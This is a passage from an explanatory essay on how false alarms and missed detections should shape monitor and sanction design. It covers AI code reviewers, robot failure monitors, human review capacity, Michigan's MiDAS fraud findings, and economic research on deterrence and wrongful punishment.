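Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would take two hours to deal with later is worth making if it is more than 12% likely to be correct. For a bug that would take 20 minutes, the threshold is 50%. If fixing a typo saves only 4 minutes, a comment about it isn't worth making even when it is certainly correct, because checking the comment takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a comment on a typo in a personal research notebook.

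They accepted a modest loss of recall in return for higher precision and developers' trust, because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy. Teams can change this balance with written instructions, which range from reporting only critical, certain breakages to sharing as many findings as possible.

Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and a little surrounding text. When the team gave a model access to the whole codebase and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

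OpenAI reports that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex's cloud version wrote on its own, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% for changes written by people. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external proposals a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which develops the product.

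The 52.7% also doesn't measure precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something trivial, or make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing. If precision were 52.7%, then under the illustrative figures above the comments would save time overall as long as the average correct one saved more than about 18 minutes. The 52.7% doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed either. The team measured recall on bugs that people had already found, so those tests could not count the ones nobody had noticed. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. That mistake is more dangerous if the reviewer withholds doubtful findings, because a clean review is then weaker evidence that the code is sound.

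OpenAI wants the opposite balance when it trains models to write code. Automated checks score the model's output, and the company prefers to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even with more false alarms, because no developer has to read each one. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to rely on guesses about what the programmer intended. A deployed reviewer has to work on ambiguous code with incomplete specifications, and it loses users if it keeps raising objections based on a misreading.

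False alarms still matter in training, because a model that learns to pass an over-sensitive check may write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. Trębacz and colleagues expect that a single checker used for both training and deployment could fail at both, so they train the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

### How many false alarms a robot monitor can afford

Once a designer has quantified the losses from responding to a flag, they can calculate the highest false-positive rate at which a monitor is still better than no monitor. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) does this for monitors designed to detect when a robot's task is going wrong. The robots run on programs that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. An alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts the task again.

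Let p be the share of runs that would fail, d the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and s the saving from stopping one of them early. Let f be the share of successful runs that the monitor interrupts, and k the cost of one such interruption. Per run, the monitor saves p × d × s and wastes (1 − p) × f × k. Setting the two equal gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p ÷ (1 − p) × d × s ÷ k

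In one setting, a monitor raised the alarm when the robot's arm had stopped making progress. About 13.7% of runs failed, each lasting the full 220 steps allowed. The monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133, so a correct alarm saved an average of 87 steps. The researchers counted the time taken by a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset, which makes 87 steps equivalent to about 0.09 resets. An unnecessary interruption was equivalent to about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to be reset and attempt the task again, and the new attempt could fail.

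Out of 1,000 runs, 137 fail. The monitor catches about 121 of these and saves about 10.8 resets in total. False alarms would cancel that saving at a break-even rate of 1.01%, or fewer than nine of the 863 successful runs. The monitor actually interrupted 7.25% of successful runs, about 63 in all, which lost about 78 resets. In a second setting, with a different robot program, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

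When failures are rare, the break-even false-alarm rate is low because only failing runs produce savings, while every successful run can produce a false alarm. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed and the other inputs stayed the same, the monitor would catch about nine failures and save 0.8 resets. That is less than the loss from one false alarm among the 990 successful runs, so the break-even rate would fall to about 0.06%. For rare failures, this rate falls roughly in proportion to the failure rate, so a team that improves its robots also has to improve its monitor or switch it off.

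About two thirds of the alarms in the first setting were correct, but the monitor needed a precision of about 93% to break even, because interrupting a successful run lost about fourteen times as much as a correct alarm gained. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could interrupt no more than 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs in that setting without doing net harm.

Changing the response helped more than one would expect from the detection scores. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the monitors' excess cost fell by factors of 3.1 to 13.4, but none clearly beat leaving the robot alone in the two main settings. When the researchers chose each monitor's threshold to minimise cost, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data in five of eight cases. Monitors did better where failures were common. On a deliberately weakened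 robot program, one type of monitor lowered costs in three of six evaluations, with its largest gain where 34% of runs failed.

These results all come from simulation, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the penalties themselves. Every failure in their data was a robot running out of time, so missing one wasted some steps but broke nothing. If a failing robot could damage its surroundings or injure someone, s might be hundreds of times larger, and a monitor with a 7% false-alarm rate could be well worth having.

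### Using reviewers where they help most

Many organisations have a person review a flag before they act on it. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study the usual arrangement, in which the program decides the clear cases and refers those between two thresholds to a reviewer. They assume a fixed budget of reviews, a reviewer who makes no mistakes and calibrated probabilities, and ask which cases the reviewer should see.

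If all errors count equally, a program that has to decide alone picks the likelier answer, and its chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A review removes that risk and is most useful when p is 50%, so the reviewer should see the cases closest to even odds.

False accusations usually do more harm than misses, which raises the probability of guilt at which review is most valuable. Muric and Minton mention unequal harms but don't work out their effect. If a miss counts as 1 and a false accusation as r, the program's expected loss without review is the smaller of p and r(1 − p), where p is the probability of guilt. This loss is largest at p = r ÷ (1 + r), the threshold for flagging without review. With r = 9, reviewing a case at 50% removes an expected loss of 0.5, and reviewing one at 90% removes 0.9. A reviewer with little time should start with the agents closest to the threshold.

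The investigation budget determines the width of the band. The earlier example with r = 9 set a penalty of 0.3 for each investigation and referred cases between 30% and about 97%. If that refers too many cases, the designer can raise this penalty until the workload fits the budget. At 0.6, the band shrinks to between 60% and about 93%. Some violators between 30% and 60% then escape, and some innocent agents between about 93% and 97% receive a flag that a reviewer might have stopped.

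In their simulations of 10,000 cases, Muric and Minton found that the upper threshold made little difference to the number of true positives, because they counted a violator above the lower threshold as caught whether the program or the perfect reviewer did the flagging. The upper threshold matters for the innocent because every false accusation in the model comes from cases above it.

Real reviewers get tired, and a monitor that refers too many cases can wear out the people who are meant to correct it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for programs that run commands on a computer. A guard scores each proposed action for risk and either allows it or refers it to a person. The reviewer is perfect up to a capacity C, and beyond that

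reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never below 0.2

Turan modelled a reviewer with a capacity of 25, ran the model on 125 actions and compared referral rates. The share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard refers everything |
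|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, referring every action lets through more danger than referring about two thirds of them. This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure on people. One author labelled the actions, and 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The percentages therefore don't show how many cases a real guard should refer.

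The model is more useful for setting the penalty for a false alarm. Turan's table assigns a loss of 1 to referring a safe action and 50 to allowing the worst kind of dangerous one. If reviewers never tired, a guard minimising these losses would refer almost everything. But once a reviewer is past capacity, each unnecessary referral lowers their reliability on every later review by two percentage points, until it reaches the floor. If ten of the worst actions are still to come, the expected loss from one false alarm is 10 × 0.02 × 50, or 10. This is ten times the loss listed in the table, even though the reviewer took no longer than usual to read the referral.

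### A second check

Requiring a second check first also makes a severe response safer. With a cutoff of 1, the monitor of 10,000 agents flags 84 of the 100 violators and 1,571 innocent agents. Suppose an auditor then examines every flagged agent, confirming 90% of the violators and wrongly confirming 5% of the innocent agents.

If the auditor's errors are independent of the monitor's, the auditor confirms the flags on about 76 violators and 79 innocent agents, and precision rises from 5% to 49%. Independence here means that flagged innocent agents are no more likely to fail the audit than other innocent agents, and flagged violators are no more likely to fail it than other violators. A flag is 5.3 times as probable for a violator as for an innocent agent, and a failed audit is 18 times as probable. These likelihood ratios multiply, so the two together are about 95 times as probable for a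 violator.

Raising the monitor's own cutoff to 2.41 would also reduce false accusations to 79, but the monitor would then catch only 34 violators. The auditor catches more than twice as many by bringing in new evidence, but this requires 1,655 audits.

Now suppose the auditor relies on some of the same evidence as the monitor. Its error rate over all innocent agents is still 5%, but its errors fall mainly on agents who look suspicious, and it wrongly confirms 20% of the innocent agents the monitor flagged.

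| Procedure | Violators flagged | Innocents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone, cutoff 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| Monitor alone, cutoff 2.41 | 34 | 79 | 30% |
| Monitor, then independent auditor | 76 | 79 | 49% |
| Monitor, then auditor with correlated errors | 76 | 314 | 19% |

False accusations quadruple, even though the correlation coefficient between the two sets of errors is only about 0.3. Correlation among violators might help, since the ones the monitor catches may also be easier for the auditor to recognise, but it can add at most eight correct flags.

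Testing the auditor on randomly chosen innocent agents would give a 5% error rate in both cases, so the designer has to test it on innocent agents the monitor has already flagged. The auditor's check is more likely to be independent of the monitor's if the auditor uses different records, hears from the accused and doesn't see the monitor's verdict first.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession that pushed the state's unemployment rate to 15.3% (University of Michigan, 2024).

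*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, describes how a flag led to a penalty. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between a claimant's benefits and an employer's records, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper received a finding of intentional fraud. Claimants who chose certain multiple-choice answers received the same finding, even if they also indicated that the false information was unintentional. The program had no means of determining intent.

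The system then demanded repayment of the benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state could seize tax refunds and garnish wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account in 2014, the year after her benefits ended. The agency charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming.

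The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the official error count. Reviewers went back over 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimants had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these. In the other 22,589 cases, the computer had raised the suspicion and then passed it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. Together that makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. (The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported.)

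If the later review was right, fraud findings made by the computer alone had a precision of about 15%. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. In others, the quarterly wages the employer reported were not for the weeks the person had claimed. The system was better at detecting discrepancies than fraud, but the agency punished people for fraud.

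A discrepancy may justify sending a letter, and proof of an overpayment may justify asking for the money back, but a penalty of four times the overpayment needs evidence of intent. Even at a penalty ratio of 1, the agency should have fined only people who were more likely guilty than not. MiDAS in effect applied the same threshold to all three responses, and that threshold was high enough only for sending a letter.

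The investigators' 44% reversal rate is consistent with their check being only partly independent of the computer's. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff could make fraud findings by following the computer's decision rules, which treated silence as fraud. The two groups of cases may also have differed in difficulty, so the gap between 85% and 44% is not a reliable measure of what the investigators added.

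CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. But only examiners who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. The firm also wanted to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too punitive. That reluctance had acted as a rough penalty on false accusations, and the automated system had nothing to replace it.

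Appeals did not make up for the missing review. They resolved only 4,955 fraud cases in the same period, about 7% of the total. The district court found that notification errors left many people unaware of a finding until the deadline had passed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), an appeals court later took a more favourable view of the procedure for the four remaining plaintiffs, noting that each had received notices and had a chance to appeal before the state collected anything. The court granted two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

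The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have since investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they needed more information. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

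### Matching the sanction to the evidence

If strong evidence justifies a severe response, weaker evidence might justify a mild one. *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman, 2017) defends this idea for criminal law and argues that legislatures already practise it. Someone whose guilt is hard to prove may be convicted of a lesser offence that needs less evidence and carries a lighter sentence. Plea bargains have a similar effect, since a defendant with a 98% chance of conviction will accept a harsher deal than one with a 75% chance.

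Henrik Lando offers one argument for grading. Suppose a court has ten years of prison to divide between two defendants, one 95% likely to be guilty and the other 90%. If each gets five years, the expected punishment of the guilty averages 4.625 years per defendant. Giving seven years to the likelier offender and three to the other raises the average to 4.675. But as Teichman notes, giving all ten years to the likelier offender raises it further, to 4.75. The argument therefore favours punishing only where the evidence is strongest, which is close to what courts already claim to do.

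The legal scholar Talia Fisher argued that many short sentences deter more than a few long ones, because the first year in prison is usually worse than the last. Teichman objected that this doesn't apply to fines, where people tend to fear a small chance of a large loss more than a large chance of a small one.

Teichman finds stronger support in crimes that are systematically hard to prove. A bribe can look like a gift or a campaign contribution, and a careful offender may expect never to be convicted beyond reasonable doubt. A longer sentence does not deter someone who expects no conviction, but a mild sanction on weaker evidence would deter them at least a little. He adds that people who learn about risks from experience tend to ignore rare events, so frequent mild penalties may influence them more than rare severe ones. The experiments behind this claim involve repeated choices between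 unmarked keys with different payoffs, which is quite different from deciding whether to commit a crime. Lowering the standard of proof also discourages some lawful acts, and lighter sanctions can offset some of that effect.

The main objection is that mild sanctions make it easier to punish people on weak evidence. Some of Teichman's own material supports this. Police can arrest someone on much less evidence than a conviction requires, and employers and landlords may then use the arrest record against that person even without a conviction. He also cites psychological research in which decision-makers demanded more proof when the sanction was more severe, even though the legal standard was the same. A reform that halves the penalty may therefore lead officials to punish on less evidence than the reformers intended.

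A milder punishment doesn't always justify a lower threshold. If a fine one tenth as large does one tenth of the harm to an innocent person and one tenth of the good against a violator, the ratio of harm to benefit is unchanged. The threshold should fall only if the harm shrinks by a larger proportion than the benefit. A one-day freeze on an account can meet this condition, because it stops a theft in progress and is easy to undo. A small fine may not meet it if the fine leaves an innocent person with a permanent record of fraud.

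Lowering the threshold shifts harm onto innocent people, even when it is justified. In the data-theft example, dismissals alone would cause innocent account holders about $500 of expected harm, because the monitor almost never reaches 91% certainty. Freezing accounts when the monitor is more than 20% certain harms 46 innocent people, at a total cost of about $50,000, and gains about $160,000 from acting against thieves. The company gains overall, but the 46 people who lose a day's work don't share that gain unless the company compensates them.

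Teichman's lesser offences punish conduct merely because it often goes with a crime, so a judge may have to convict someone whom the judge knows to be innocent of that crime. His remedy is to let defendants show that the usual connection doesn't hold in their case. This protects the accused only if they know what they have to explain and have time to explain it. The new MiDAS questionnaire did not give claimants the facts behind the suspicion or warn them that failing to reply would count as fraud.

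## How wrongful punishment weakens deterrence

Agents who know how a monitor works can take its mistakes into account when they decide whether to break a rule. Misses encourage violations by making them safer. False accusations also encourage violations, because agents have less to gain from complying if the monitor may punish them anyway.

### Png's result

Suppose an agent can gain g by breaking a rule, and every flag carries a sanction that costs the agent f. An agent who complies faces an expected sanction of f × false-positive rate. One who violates gains g and faces an expected sanction of f × recall. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average outcome, complies when the extra expected sanction outweighs the gain:

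f × (recall − false-positive rate) > g

Statisticians call the difference in brackets Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing both sides by g and by J gives

f ÷ g > 1 ÷ J

Recall is 1 minus the miss rate, so J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Raising either error rate by one percentage point lowers J by 0.01, and the sanction has to rise by the same amount in either case to compensate. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit this result to the economist Ivan Png, who published it in 1986.

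The equivalence holds for rates, not for numbers of people. Rizzolli and Stanca's statement that convicting one more innocent person does as much damage as acquitting one more guilty person is true only if the two groups are the same size. In the running example, one percentage point of misses is one violator, and one percentage point of false positives is 99 innocent agents. One extra miss therefore weakens deterrence as much as 99 extra false accusations.

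The condition also assumes that the monitor checks every agent and that violators keep what they gained. If it checks a random half of the agents, the sanction has to be twice as large. If a flag also takes away the gain, the violator keeps g only when the monitor misses the violation, and the condition becomes f × J > g × miss rate. With the cutoff at 1 in the running example, a sanction of about 0.23g would be enough. The two errors would no longer be equivalent, because an extra percentage point of misses would raise the required sanction about five times as much as an extra point of false positives.

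### Where deterrence is greatest

Raising the cutoff slightly spares some innocent agents and lets some violators go. J rises if the share of innocents spared is larger than the share of violators let go, which happens when the evidence at the cutoff is more probable under innocence than under guilt. J therefore peaks where the likelihood ratio is 1. In the running example, this happens at a score of 1, where J is 0.84 − 0.16, or about 0.68.

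| Cutoff | J | Sanction needed to deter | Expected sanction on a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2.1g | 1.05g |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5g | 0.23g |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2.1g | 0.05g |
| 3.30 (r = 1 at a 1% base rate) | 0.097 | 10g | 0.005g |
| 4.45 (r = 10 at a 1% base rate) | 0.007 | 140g | 0.0006g |

The last two rows use the decision rule's thresholds for penalty ratios of 1 and 10. These thresholds protect innocent agents very well but deter only if the sanction is enormous.

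The base rate does not affect where the peak is, because each agent compares its own chances under two courses of action, and the number of other violators does not change that comparison. The decision rule does depend on the base rate, so the two can conflict sharply. At a base rate of 1%, an agent who scores exactly 1 is 99% likely to be innocent, and flagging that agent would be right only if the harm of a false accusation were no more than about a hundredth of the gain from a correct flag. The conflict arises because the decision rule weighs the benefit and harm of a flag after agents have acted, while J measures how the whole policy affects what they do beforehand.

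The conflict is sharper when deterrence succeeds. Suppose the sanction is slightly above 1.5g, every agent complies, and the monitor doesn't change its policy. It then flags about 1,590 of the 10,000 agents, all innocent, so its precision is zero.

Some legal scholars have held that deterrence is greatest when courts require a preponderance of the evidence, the American civil standard under which a claim must be more likely true than not. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, objects that this holds only if the court assumes that guilty and innocent defendants are equally common, regardless of the actual proportions. For an act that few people commit, a court that used the actual base rate would demand much stronger evidence.

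### Risk aversion and loss aversion

Png's condition assumes that losing a dollar hurts everyone equally. But most people are risk averse, which in the standard theory means that the more money they have, the less each extra dollar matters to them. Rizzolli and Stanca show that false accusations and misses are then no longer equivalent. A false accusation takes f from someone who did not collect the gain, while a miss saves f for someone who did. The first person is poorer, so the same sum matters more to them.

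Suppose a person has €10, can steal another €10 and would be fined €10 if accused, and that the value of money to them is its square root. A wrongful fine takes them from €10 to nothing, a loss of 3.16 units of value. Escaping a deserved fine leaves them with €20 instead of €10, a gain of 1.31 units. A one-percentage-point rise in the rate of false accusations would then weaken deterrence about 2.4 times as much as the same rise in the rate of misses.

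Wrongful fines may also weaken deterrence because people seem to feel a loss from their starting position more strongly than an equal gain, and a wrongful fine is such a loss. A wrongful fine may also undermine the rule itself in a way that a guilty person's escape does not, because an institution's instructions carry less weight when it punishes someone for following them. Nicita and Rizzolli's *In Dubio Pro Reo. Behavioral Explanations of Pro-defendant Bias in Procedures* adds that people tend to overweight small probabilities, so a remote risk of wrongful conviction can influence them more than it should.

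### Two theft experiments

Rizzolli and Stanca tested these ideas on students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each participant decided whether to take €10 from another person, without knowing how much money that person had. A random draw later determined whose decision in each pair took effect. Thieves risked a €10 fine but kept the money they had taken, and honest participants sometimes risked the same fine.

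The first experiment, in 2009, had 48 participants, who each made ten choices and learned the results only at the end. They stole in 29.2% of choices when the system made no errors, 81.3% when a thief had a 50% chance of escaping the fine, 86.5% when an honest person had a 50% chance of being fined, and 77.1% when each error had a probability of 25%. J was 0.5 in all three conditions with errors, and theft rose to a broadly similar level in each, as Png's result predicts. The difference between the two kinds of error was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

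The second experiment, in 2011, had 144 new participants, who each made a single choice. In both experiments the researchers also varied how much money participants started with. The figures above are for those who started with €10.

| Error, with a probability of 50% | Starting money | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| Thief escapes the fine | €10 | 75.0% |
| Honest person pays the fine | €10 | 91.7% |
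| Thief escapes the fine | €0 | 94.4% |
| Honest person pays the fine | €20 | 77.8% |

In the first two rows, wrongful fines led to more theft than wrongful escapes did (p = 0.03). But the average gain from stealing was €5 in all four conditions, and the last two rows show why the difference in the first two is misleading. Someone who starts with €10 and may be wrongly fined has a 50% chance of ending with nothing if they are honest, but keeps €10 for certain if they steal. Someone who starts with nothing and may escape the fine ends with nothing if they are honest, but has a 50% chance of €10 if they steal. In both cases, stealing raises expected utility by half the difference in utility between €10 and nothing. In the other two conditions, it raises expected utility by half the difference between €20 and €10.

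When Rizzolli and Stanca compared conditions with the same utility gain, the asymmetry disappeared. Where honesty could leave a participant with nothing, the theft rate was 91.7% with wrongful fines and 94.4% with wrongful escapes. Where it could not, the rates were 77.8% and 75.0%. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign that loss aversion or a special dislike of wrongful punishment had any further effect.

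The experiments are good evidence that wrongful punishment encourages violation, but weaker evidence of how large this effect is in practice. With J at 0.5, a fine would have had to exceed €20 to deter a risk-neutral participant, and the fine was €10. The participants were therefore choosing between honesty and a theft that paid on average, and the error rates were far higher than most institutions would tolerate. They also had money outside the laboratory, so €10 should hardly have changed how much they valued another €10. The results fit risk aversion only if people judged the experiment's payments separately from the rest of their wealth. No one learned who had paid a fine, so shame could not influence the choice. Rizzolli and Stanca suggest that public shame might deter people when guilty people sometimes escape, but not when innocent people can be shamed too.

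### Later tests of the equivalence

Later experiments have found that errors weaken deterrence, but have not settled whether wrongful punishments do more damage than misses. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2015), in *Wrongful convictions and non-monetary sanctions*, report that Markussen, Putterman and Tyran found instead in 2014 that misses did more damage to cooperation, in an experiment where participants decided how much to contribute to a common fund. An earlier experiment of the same type, by Grechenig and colleagues in 2010, had found that errors greatly undermined deterrence.

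Rizzolli and Tremewan also point out that the argument from risk aversion applies only to monetary sanctions. If the punishment is unpleasant work, and having more money makes it no easier to bear, a wrongful punishment is exactly as bad for an innocent person as a deserved one is for a thief. The two errors are then equivalent again. They planned to test this by making convicted participants do a tedious computer task, but their early draft had only preliminary data.

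The equivalence also requires that innocent and guilty people receive the same punishment. *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* (Sarel, 2020) shows that when punishments differ, each error weakens deterrence in proportion to its sanction. Judges who are unsure of guilt may convict but give a lighter sentence. Innocent people usually look less guilty, so they would receive lighter sentences on average. Sarel compared American defendants who were later exonerated with other convicted defendants and found that the exonerated had received lower punishments. Among the exonerated, punishments were higher for those with more misleading evidence against them. If the pattern is general, a false conviction weakens deterrence somewhat less than Png's result implies. But exonerations include only the wrongful convictions that were discovered, which may not be typical.

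Sarel also cites an argument by Lando and Mungan that misses usually matter more, because people who stay innocent are less likely to face a court. In Png's condition, everyone has the same chance of being examined. If violators attract more attention, only a few of the people who comply reach court and risk being wrongly punished.

### Convicting the wrong person

Lando's objection is more fundamental and rests on his distinction between mistakes about the act and mistakes about identity. Png's argument holds for mistakes about the act, because a driver who keeps to the limit risks a camera error that a speeding driver would not face. But a misread number plate can bring a driver a fine f whether or not they were speeding. If the chance of this is e, the driver expects to lose e × f either way, so the term cancels when they compare speeding with keeping to the limit.

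The same applies to robbery. Someone who decides against robbing a bank does not risk conviction for that robbery, because it never happens. They may still be convicted of a robbery that someone else commits, but robbing a bank themselves would not remove that risk.

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that convicting the wrong person also lets a guilty person go. In their example, criminals have a 50% chance of conviction and a fine of $50, so the expected fine is $25. Suppose everyone also has a 10% chance of being convicted of someone else's crime. That adds $5 to the expected fine for guilty and innocent people alike, so the difference between them is still $25, as Lando says. But if these convictions replace correct ones, a criminal's chance of conviction for their own crime falls to 40%. Staying honest then avoids an expected fine of only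 $20, so more people find crime worthwhile.

The disagreement is about what would have happened without the wrongful conviction. Garoupa and Rizzolli assume that each wrongful conviction frees a criminal. This is true for a monitor that has to name one agent for every known incident, but not when the police would otherwise have convicted no one, because the criminal would have escaped anyway. Lando accepts that a wrongful conviction can end an investigation that would have succeeded, and estimates the effect. Even if wrongful convictions amounted to 10% of offences, and 30% of them had stopped the police from finding the culprit, eliminating them all would raise the expected sanction by only three percentage points of the full sentence, compared with ten on Garoupa and Rizzolli's assumption.

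Lando makes an exception for criminals who frame someone else, because they have good reason to expect that a wrongful conviction will protect them. Other indirect effects could strengthen or weaken deterrence. For example, a person with a criminal record may be more likely to be suspected of later crimes, which makes a first conviction a worse prospect and increases deterrence.

Nicita and Rizzolli also argue that if false convictions had no effect on deterrence, the standard of evidence that deters best would be zero, and courts should convict everyone brought before them. A designer who takes Lando's view therefore needs another reason to protect the innocent. Lando acknowledges this and suggests fairness or the harm of a punishment that achieves nothing. Even on his argument, mistakes about the act weaken deterrence as much as before when people are simply choosing whether to violate.

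False convictions may also weaken deterrence by reducing the stigma of a conviction. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that they make criminal records less meaningful. In the running example, only about 5% of flags are correct at the cutoff of 1 that maximises J, so an employer who knew this would have little reason to reject a flagged applicant. If much of the sanction f comes from other people's reactions, f shrinks as precision falls. Deterrence then depends on the base rate, and the best cutoff is above 1.

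### When punishment is costly

Fines can be cheap to collect, but prison harms the prisoner and costs the public money, and suspending an account stops useful work. In *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) add these losses to Png's model. They minimise the harm from crime plus the harm and expense of punishing both guilty and innocent people, without giving extra moral weight to punishing the innocent.

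Their argument starts at the cutoff where deterrence is greatest. Because J is at its peak there, raising the cutoff slightly has almost no effect on the number of violations. But the monitor punishes fewer people, both guilty and innocent, so the cost of punishment falls. Therefore, if punishment has any cost, the best cutoff is above the point where the likelihood ratio is 1.

In the running example, the first increases in the cutoff above 1 spare many innocent agents for a small loss of deterrence. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.2 lowers J from 0.683 to 0.673 and raises the sanction needed from 1.46g to 1.49g, while the monitor flags about 430 fewer innocent agents and 5 fewer violators. Cutoffs below 1 are never worthwhile if punishment has drawbacks of its own. A cutoff of 0 has the same J as a cutoff of 2, but flags 4,950 innocent agents instead of 225.

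The best cutoff depends on the cost of punishment relative to the harm from a violation. If the harm is very large or the sanction costs little, the best cutoff stays near the one that maximises deterrence. If punishment is expensive and the violation is minor, it moves well above that point. Rizzolli and Saraceno use this to explain why criminal courts require stronger evidence than authorities that impose administrative penalties.

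Kaplow warns against assuming that costly sanctions always justify a stricter standard. A stricter standard reduces the chance of punishment for each act but also leads to more acts that might be punished. At the peak of J the second effect vanishes, which is why Rizzolli and Saraceno get a clear answer. As the standard rises past that peak, deterrence falls faster, and punishing the extra violators can cost more than the monitor saves by punishing a smaller share of violators.

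### Deterrence against chilling

In Png's condition, an agent either violates or complies, and cannot avoid the monitor. Often, agents can also stay away from any activity that might look like a violation. In Lando's mild version of this, a driver who fears that a camera will overestimate their speed can drive well below the limit, so moderate measurement error may make drivers too cautious. Error encourages speeding only when the measurements are so poor that slowing down hardly helps.

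Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, calls the loss of useful behaviour "chilling" and argues that a designer should weigh it against deterrence. His examples include doctors who may turn away high-risk patients because they fear wrongful malpractice claims, and companies that may avoid aggressive competition or useful collaboration because a court could mistake it for an antitrust violation.

His model has two groups. Members of one can commit an act that benefits them but harms others, and members of the other can do something harmless that looks similar. Each person acts if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction. Lowering the evidence threshold deters some harmful acts and chills some harmless ones. If sanctions are costless transfers of money, the best threshold is where these effects balance:

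likelihood ratio at the cutoff = (useful acts stopped × value of each) ÷ (harmful acts stopped × net harm of each)

The cutoff depends on the acts that a small increase in the expected sanction would stop. Net harm is the harm to others minus the violator's own benefit. Suppose an extra $1,000 of expected sanction would stop three useful acts worth $20,000 each and one harmful act with a net harm of $30,000. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff should be the $60,000 of lost value divided by the $30,000 of prevented net harm, or 2, which corresponds to a score of about 1.35 in the running example.

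This resembles the earlier rule, in which the required likelihood ratio was r times the number of innocents per violator, except that only people whose behaviour would change count. People who would carry on regardless add nothing to the harm from chilling, however many there are, and violators whom no sanction could deter add nothing to the benefit. The probability of guilt at the best threshold can therefore be almost anything from far below 50% to near certainty.

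A designer can also increase deterrence by inspecting more agents or raising the sanction, and both can have a smaller chilling effect than lowering the cutoff. With the cutoff at 2, recall is 22 times the false-positive rate, so more inspections raise a violator's expected sanction by 22 times as much as an innocent agent's. Lowering the cutoff sanctions agents on weaker evidence, and raises a violator's expected sanction by only about 7.4 times as much as an innocent agent's. For the same increase in deterrence, it therefore adds about three times as much to an innocent agent's expected sanction as more inspections would.

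Kaplow concludes that a designer should raise the sanction and the cutoff together. In the table for the running example, raising the cutoff from 1 to 3.30 and the sanction from 1.5g to 10g preserves deterrence and reduces a compliant agent's expected sanction from 0.23g to 0.005g. But about one compliant agent in 2,000 is then sanctioned 10g, which is a serious objection if people are risk averse or cannot pay. Judges may also respond to harsher sanctions by convicting less often. Sarel notes that James Andreoni modelled this response in 1991 and that later experiments and court data support it. A higher official sanction could therefore reduce deterrence.

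### How a stricter threshold can increase false convictions

A stricter threshold for punishment always lowers the chance that a given innocent act is punished. Kaplow shows that it can still increase the number of innocent people punished, because more people choose to act when the risk is lower.

Suppose 1,000 firms are considering a lawful discount that a competition authority could mistake for predatory pricing (selling cheaply to drive out rivals). The discount's value to each firm varies, spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. The authority examines every discount, and the penalty is $500,000. Its evidence has the same distributions as the scores in the running example. Each firm goes ahead if the discount is worth more than the expected penalty.

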